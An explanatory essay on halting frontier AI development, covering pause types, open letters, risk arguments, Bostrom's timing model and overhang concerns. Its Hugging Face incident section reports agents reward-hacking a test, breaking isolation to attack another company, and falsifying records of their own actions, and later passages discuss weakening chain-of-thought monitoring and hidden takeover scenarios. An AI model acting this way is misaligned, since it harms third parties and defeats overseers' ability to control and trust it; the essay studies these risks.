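# Should the development of frontier AI models be halted, and would a halt hold against economic incentives?

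## What would it mean to halt frontier-model development?

Since March 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, employees and executives of AI companies have called for a stop or slowdown in the development of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude models. A halt, or pause, would stop the training of models beyond a stated level, either for a fixed time or until developers met some condition, while existing models stayed in use. A common objection is that a halt would not last, because the next model is worth too much to companies, investors, users and governments. Both positions depend on what companies would have to stop doing, which in turn depends on how they build a model.

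### How companies build a frontier model

Most frontier models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it, one word or word fragment at a time. Billions of adjustable numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, determine the continuation. Developers start with random values instead of choosing the numbers themselves, then run the model over an enormous collection of text. Whenever the model predicts the next fragment badly, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly towards values that would have given a better prediction. This single long computation is called a training run.

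The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then carry out pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then makes the base model more useful or more capable. Developers show it worked examples, reward the answers that human raters prefer and, in mathematics and programming, reward answers that a computer can check. Engineers build the finished model into a product (GPT-5 is a model, ChatGPT a product) and deploy it, making it available to customers (external deployment) or to the company's own staff (internal deployment). Developers can keep updating the model with more post-training without repeating the pre-training. Capability accumulates over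 these updates, so anyone who wants to stop "training" has to say whether they count.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it performs. The total is the number of chips, times the seconds they work, times the operations each chip completes per second. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If each chip sustained 100 trillion operations a second, about a third of the rated speed of chips at the time, the run took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

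Up to GPT-4, each generation of GPT took around a hundred times the computation of its predecessor. Companies pay for this because models trained with more computation tend to be better. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. But chip performance per dollar has risen only about 49% a year since 2023, much more slowly than computation, so the cost of a training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year.

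Longer training runs will soon stop making up the difference. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because a company that started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake one still finishing an old run. Further growth in training compute will therefore have to come mostly from more chips. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 25 times as much as GPT-4, and cost around $500 million.

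GPT-5 broke the pattern by using less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates, in round numbers, that developers once used about a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, say $200 million against $2 million. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason step by step before answering. With these methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match the old performance with only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI, under pressure from rivals, focused on post-training a smaller model, which beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary because post-training computation was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the cost.

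Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of the computing power OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments, with less going to final training runs or serving customers. A rule that banned only large final training runs would still allow those experiments, which is how developers find better methods.

### Four demands that go by the name of a pause

People use "pause" to mean at least four things: stopping training above some level, stopping release, withdrawing models already in use, and slowing progress. These measures would affect different people.

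A halt to training would fall on the few companies that can afford a frontier run. In the United States these are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and in China they include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their research teams would have to cancel or cut short any run expected to exceed the limit, and firms that rent out chips might have to turn such jobs away. Customers would notice nothing at first. The limit itself is hard to define. Limiting capability would address what people worry about directly, but nobody knows precisely how capable a model will be until the run is over. Companies can calculate a run's FLOP in advance, but FLOP tracks capability only loosely, as GPT-5 shows. OpenAI carried out a partial halt of its own in the summer of 2026, when it paused some frontier development after its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

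A halt to release is less restrictive, because the company may still finish the model and let its own staff use it, but may not offer it to customers. Companies already do this for short periods. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for six months after training it. In 2026 it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests because the model's hacking abilities might have reached the level the company classes as "critical", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Governments can also impose a halt to release. After US officials judged the capabilities of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, concerning, OpenAI delayed its full rollout and split it into restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reported.

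A release halt would not stop work inside the company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that, days after Astra came out, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased and more powerful model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Anthropic has said that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code. A company under a release halt could therefore keep using a model the public never sees to help build the next one.

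Withdrawal is the harshest of the four for users, because it takes away something they have. The company that runs the model would have to switch off access, and every business that had built the model into its products would have to find a substitute or do without. This is feasible when the model is on the developer's servers. Anthropic suspended its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, then restored them. Withdrawal is not feasible with open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, so an order to withdraw a capability would have to come within that time to have much effect.

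Pacing, or slowing the rate of advance, would let every company keep training and releasing models, but within a speed limit. This could be a cap on how much more computation a company may use than it did the year before, or a minimum wait between model generations. Someone would have to set the limit and measure progress across all the companies, which would require ongoing access to their work. Early in 2023, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The 2026 employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" also falls into this category.

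Confusing these demands leads to bad arguments on both sides. Withdrawing existing models would deprive doctors or programmers of tools they rely on, but an opponent can't use this as an objection to a halt in training, which would leave those tools in place and prevent only better ones from arriving later. Similarly, a delayed product launch shows that a company can postpone a release, but a supporter can't use it as proof that companies can give up the next training run, which is a much larger sacrifice.

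### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

The demand for a halt became widely known through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits. The halt would apply only to this training. The signatories said they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and they looked forward to a long "AI summer" in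 which society would enjoy and adapt to the systems it already had.

Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among more than 1,100 people who signed the letter at the start, and the count later passed 31,000. The organisers did not check names at first and had to remove Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. Fortune (2023) noted on publication that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. A ban on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would also have stopped OpenAI at once, because it had the strongest model available, while a competitor with a weaker model could have kept training until it caught up.

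Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event on 13 April 2023. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). An early draft had stated that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," Altman said. He added that the company was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues, which the letter had left out.

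In this reply, Altman made no promise and accepted no check. OpenAI did roughly what the letter asked for a while, but it was between model generations and continued its work on GPT-4. The following month, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, which ranked extinction from AI as a risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war but included no request to stop any work (Fortune, 2023). O'Brien (2025) recalled in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that none of the major companies heeded the call for a pause, and that Musk was founding his own AI company at the time.

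On 22 October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, defines the term as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. The number of signatories has since passed 134,000. Unlike the 2023 demand, this one sets conditions instead of an end date, and it applies to a kind of system that did not yet exist, so no company had to cancel a training run when it was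 published. Russell, who signed both documents, said of the second, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense."

In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the industry. In June, Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, and in July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

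### What "GPT-5-class" meant, and what it means now

In the spring of 2023, people calling for a halt wanted to stop a "GPT-5-class" system. The phrase meant the generation after GPT-4. Based on the trend, people expected it to use a hundred times the computation, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, and to bring a jump in ability as large as the previous one. Transformer compares a training run of that size to an ordinary laptop working for 30 million years. Many expected the model as early as November 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably tried to build it at least once and released the result as GPT-4.5.

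OpenAI released the model it eventually named GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described it as "our best AI system yet". By then, the two senses of the phrase no longer applied to the same models. GPT-5 was the next generation in ability, but its training run was far smaller than 10²⁷ FLOP. If governments had responded to the 2023 letter by banning runs of that size, the ban would not have covered GPT-5.

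Developers have since surpassed GPT-5 several times. OpenAI replaced it with a series of successors up to GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, Astra solved 88% of the tasks in a test of analysing software without its source code, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself well ahead of GPT-5. PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Astra was trained on 100,000 of the company's chips. That is four times the number reported for GPT-4, and each of the newer chips is much faster.

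GPT-5-class systems already exist, so it is too late to demand a halt before they are developed. A halt now would apply to the successors of the models on the market, and each release has raised the level at which development would stop. In March 2023, a halt would have frozen the frontier at a chatbot that could pass a simulated bar exam. In September 2026, it would have frozen it at a model that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step guidance. The later halt gives up less, because society keeps far more useful systems while it waits, but it also protects against less, because some of the dangers that worried people in 2023 come from capabilities it would leave in place. Returning to the level of GPT-4 or GPT-5 would require withdrawing models that very large numbers of people use, which is a different and harder demand.

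### Two questions to keep apart

Whether a halt would be good is a separate question from whether it would hold. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His warning is a reason to want a slowdown or a halt, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's competitors would go along. Two days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His prediction about compliance could be correct even if Pachocki's warning were true.

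Whether a halt is desirable depends partly on whether every developer would keep to it. A halt that only the cautious ones keep may be worse than none, if it gives the lead to whoever cares least about the danger. Someone can therefore consistently support a universal halt and oppose a partial one. Many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" hold roughly this position: they want the world to be able to slow down, but they do not think their own employer can reasonably do it alone.

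## What is the case for halting?

Most arguments for a halt share four premises:

1. Developers cannot yet reliably align the models they build, or monitor them well enough to notice when alignment has failed.
2. Models are gaining capability faster than developers are getting better at aligning and monitoring them.
3. Some failures of a very capable model would be permanent.
4. People would use the time that a halt bought to make later models safer.

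Advocates conclude that developers should stop training more capable models, or at least wait before doing so. They disagree about which premise matters most, and therefore about how long a halt should last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue for a halt because they believe a failure would be permanent. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains the argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow a model without understanding what behaviour its billions of numbers will produce, and that training a model to succeed also trains it to pursue goals. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet humans crave ice cream. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful could end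 up pursuing something its developers never intended. If it were also smarter than humanity, they argue, it would have little use for people and would win any conflict with them, so nobody would get a second attempt. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) had already rejected a six-month pause as inadequate and called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs.

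MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed treaty calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. But MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), thinks even people who are less certain should take the question seriously. The team notes that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. With 8.3 billion people alive, lowering that risk to 9% would save 83 million lives in expectation. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can therefore still favour a halt, if it would lower the risk.

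Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, leaned in 2023 on how unprepared the world was. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon, on roughly the course they were following. He saw a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, while adequate protection might take decades. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause now. His ideal pause would also cover better algorithms and the manufacture of the most useful chips, and would last until it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk. He was much less sure about a pause with gaps in it. A US law against training runs beyond the existing frontier seemed to him probably good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show the world that the threat was serious.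 A pause by executive order, which the next president might well reverse, seemed bad. (Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

The researcher Katja Grace argues in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026) that a halt takes time to arrange, and that by the time people are confident that models are dangerous, it will be very late to start.

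### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence on whether developers can control current models comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, with each copy using a computer to work through a task on its own. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

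The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But they had read that the automatic scorer would also check how they had reached an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

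In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reports that agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. She had expected a few separate escapes. About 7% of the records the team examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Compared with the cheating she knew of from six months earlier, Cotra writes, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

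That figure is her impression and has no defined scale. She argues that another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this within about six months. The company would keep giving the agents computing power and work, and they could recruit each new model. Future agents may also be better at hiding what they do, so she is not sure there will be another warning this clear.

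But the breach looks more like negligence than proof that nobody can control such models, because the agents were working without many of OpenAI's usual protections. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Some agents also refused to take part.

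The negligence still supports the case for a halt, because the first premise is about what developers reliably do. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed a breach. It announced its involvement the next day and paused some of its training.

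METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the enormous records, and had to let the company redact non-public information. However, they took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models.

Hugging Face suffered no major damage, but a bank or hospital with weaker security might have fared much worse, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

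### Is control falling behind capability?

*An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes a wider problem that switching on the missing safeguards would not solve. Developers have two main ways to align a model, and both have weaknesses. The first is to reward good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. The Hugging Face agents, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the limits of their task. The second is to steer a model towards the better-behaved parts of the text it learned from. But if developers then train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to fit the goal.

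Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models will behave in new situations, so Pachocki considers checking their behaviour arguably even more important than alignment methods. OpenAI's main tool for this is reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or penalise that text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to disguise it. Pachocki reports that the tool is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. This is why he warns about scaling at maximum speed.

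Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, Axios reported.

AI progress may be speeding up because AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task a model can complete on its own now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. Anthropic's models could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024 and 12-hour tasks two years later. In a test of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast the following April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it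 four times as fast.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

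Many of these numbers measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. People still choose which problems to work on. When Anthropic's researchers had taken a wrong turn, its best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time. When the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

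Alignment also has no comparable measure. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so alignment is improving too. The claim that it is falling behind is based on the judgement of people close to the work and on the decline in monitoring, which are good evidence but not measurements of a gap.

### What would developers do with the extra time?

A halt helps only if something useful improves while it lasts. It would let alignment researchers catch up if they can make progress with existing models, but it would hold up their work too if they need ever more capable ones.

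Amodei thinks extra time would help alignment research more now than it would have in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do misbehave, which he says makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, though he wants to gain that time by pacing development instead of halting it.

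Opponents of a pause pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. In 2023, however, Karnofsky thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models, and that a modest increase in scale might produce catastrophic risks.

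Later events mostly support Amodei on this point. Pachocki says that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, depended on advances in reasoning models, which a long halt in March 2023 would have delayed. The same history counts against a halt now, because the next good safety method may also depend on a new model.

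Still, developers have plenty to do with the models they already have. OpenAI is building training exercises in which agents learn to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Pachocki also hopes to train monitors that combine a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important systems. The bottleneck there is now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and engineers could keep fixing them during a halt.

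Existing models can also do some of the safety research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each attempt by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing power. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is often the hard part of alignment research.

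The time needed depends on the work. Engineers can estimate how long it will take to patch known flaws, but nobody can set a date for understanding how a model will behave in new situations. *Stop AI now* (2026) makes this point against pauses by a single company or country, which might last a few months or years: "We don't even know what we need to figure out." Karnofsky thought it might be right to spend decades pausing, or making small advances followed by further pauses. Amodei's year or two makes sense only if researchers can make real progress on the most urgent problems in that time.

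### Is it easier to stop early or late?

Grace argues against delaying a halt until the last safe moment in the hope that better models will make better research assistants. She says nobody can stop at a precise moment, because a halt takes time to put into effect and capabilities keep rising in the meantime. She also expects a first halt to make a second one easier, since governments would have set up the systems for it and the public would have seen that it could be done.

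Michael Dickens adds several reasons to halt before AI reaches human level in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026). Companies would fight harder to continue once AI reached that level, because it would be worth so much money. If AI were good enough to speed up safety work, it would also speed up capability work, probably by more, because AI tends to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to measure. And if one person with the latest model could do research that used to take a team of experts, secret research would be much harder to catch. Dickens concedes that if AI begins to take people's jobs, public anger could make a later halt easier.

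Readers of Grace's post raised other doubts. One argued that after a frightening enough event, the US government could halt domestic development as quickly as it had restricted Claude Fable. But those restrictions applied to a finished model, and the reader agreed that an arrangement with China would take longer. Another doubted that practice always helps, since the measures against Covid-19 improved scientific knowledge but also hardened political opposition. A halt that the public came to see as a false alarm could also harden opposition.

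The case for halting early is stronger for a worldwide halt than for a halt by one company. A company that halts alone can pause only for as long as its lead over its rivals before it falls behind, so it has reason to save that time for when a pause would be most useful. A worldwide halt does not have this limit, and the years it would take to negotiate are a further reason to start early.

### From "unsolved" to "stop everyone"

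The weakest step in the argument is the last, from its premises to a universal halt. Pachocki and Amodei accept most of the premises but do not call for such a halt. Pachocki wants voluntary slowdowns, shared safety requirements and international coordination, while researchers keep using AI to work on alignment.

The danger of an unsolved alignment problem depends on how capable the model is. Researchers can study and correct a badly aligned model that can't do much harm. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods that work on AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first AI that can, much as tests on Earth may not show whether a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp difference between the two. If capability rises gradually, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer, and stop when the tests go badly. That would justify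 a halt under stated conditions, a weaker demand than stopping now.

Some of the danger also comes from AI that a halt would not remove. Pachocki considers the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the hacking ability of the agents in the July incident. This need would shrink if everyone stopped, but if even a few capable developers carried on, the others would have only their older defences against new attackers. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good but has a similar worry about a partial one. The case for everyone halting therefore depends on a separate claim, that others would comply.

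Sceptics of catastrophic risk dispute the danger itself. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support an extraordinary claim with thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of extraordinary evidence. Kraus has the better version of the objection, because he identifies what would have to go wrong. Alignment would have to be very hard, a misaligned system would have to overpower humanity, and society would have to do too little beforehand. Intelligence alone does not guarantee power. Companies can guard their models' weights, laboratories can secure dangerous materials, and cheap AI monitors can watch more capable systems.

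The July incident offers evidence for both sides. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart cooperated against its wishes, which makes it harder to rely on AI systems to keep one another in check. But the agents were seeking a test score, and monitors that OpenAI already knew how to build would have caught them.

Disaster can be a serious risk even if it requires several things to happen. If Kraus's three conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the risk would be 12.5%, slightly above the figure MIRI's team gives at the start of its treaty. A sceptic who calls the danger negligible has to be confident that at least one of the conditions will not be met. Kraus lacks that confidence, and thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

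A sceptic can accept that AI might cause a disaster and still oppose a halt, because other technologies have carried risks too. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, arguing that AI able to replace human labour would eventually drive most economic growth. On this view, a chance of disaster justifies a halt only if the halt would reduce that risk enough to be worth the lost growth.

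## What would a halt cost, and could it make things worse?

Many people who want a halt still want the benefits of advanced AI eventually, so how much delay they should accept depends on what people lose while they wait. Opponents add that a halt could also cause harm. Computing power might accumulate and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities, safety researchers might run out of models worth studying, the halt might never end, and governments might have to spy on everyone who owns a computer.

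### Deaths during the delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make human extinction from AI a serious subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but his latest work on the topic leans towards building superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to surgery that could kill a patient who will otherwise die of a heart condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

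About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion alive. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone or end nearly all deaths. A year's delay would then mean about 62 million more deaths, while a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.2%. Cutting the risk by a full point, from 10% to 9%, would justify about 16 months of delay. If the risk were only 5%, even a halt that removed it entirely would stop being worthwhile after six or seven years.

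Bostrom's own model starts from similar assumptions. He counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy at any risk below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

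But developers could also launch later, when it is safer. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, and works out when another year of research stops making up for the deaths during that year. This happens when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400, or 0.07%), and r is the rate at which research shrinks the risk that launching kills everyone. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and by the formula people maximise their expected years of life by launching when the risk has fallen to 19%. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait until it is down to 3.4%.

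The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong includes a table of the best delays, part of which reads:

| Remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
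| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough when research reduces the risk quickly, but waiting achieves little when research is very slow, unless the risk is extreme. The best time to launch also depends heavily on what people value. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, but someone who cares 3% less about each further year into the future should wait 29 years. If that person also expects life after the launch to be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

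One simplification makes the model's launch date too early. The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan, but most deaths come late in life, and only about 0.75% of people will die in the coming year. Using that lower rate reduces the risk at which people should launch from 19% to 6%. If they started from a 20% risk with 10% progress a year, the time they should wait would rise from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer lies in between, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

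Other critics reject the premise that only people alive today count. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, what living people want, and whether they consent. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble.

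A delay is much easier to justify if future generations count. Suppose another 100 billion people would be born if humanity survived. A catastrophe would then mean 108 billion lives lost, while a year's delay would still mean 62 million, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a thirteenth of the earlier figure. With ten trillion future people, 0.0006 points would be enough. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays could be right on this view if they lowered the risk of extinction.

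In the discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom defends the paper as a study of one component of a more plausible, complex view, and does not claim that only the present generation matters. One reader replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to live happy lives. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for their current citizens. That shows that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but the model's result depends on giving them no weight at all.

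Delay carries a risk even for someone who cares mostly about the far future, because something else could end civilisation in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk from AI against these background dangers and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought it more likely than not that without AI, humanity would be dead or in steep decline within 100 years. Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 0.7% a year, which by coincidence is close to the threshold for people alive today. But Alexander expected these troubles to take generations to reach a crisis, so a short halt would add little risk from them.

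Nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, so we don't know whether a year's delay would lower the risk by 0.75 points. The economist Gan treats this as the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In that scenario, a company could first put all its computing power into safety research, then develop at its old pace while still giving safety research whatever it could spare. This would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five. Both the 75% and the assumed effectiveness of safety research come from the forecasters' judgement.

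The objection is therefore strongest against a long halt meant to reduce a small risk, and it weakens as the halt gets shorter or the risk gets larger. If the risk is 10%, as many experts estimate, a two-year halt would have to remove about a seventh of that risk to be worthwhile for people alive today, and far less if their descendants also count.

### A jump when the halt ends

A halt could make things worse by letting unused computing power build up, which researchers call an overhang. Alexander explains this worry in his summary of a 2023 debate about pausing among people who all thought AI was dangerous. A ban on large training runs would not stop chipmakers from making more and better chips, and when the ban ended, every company could use them at once. Developers would lose the gradual progress that lets them find and fix problems in weaker models first.

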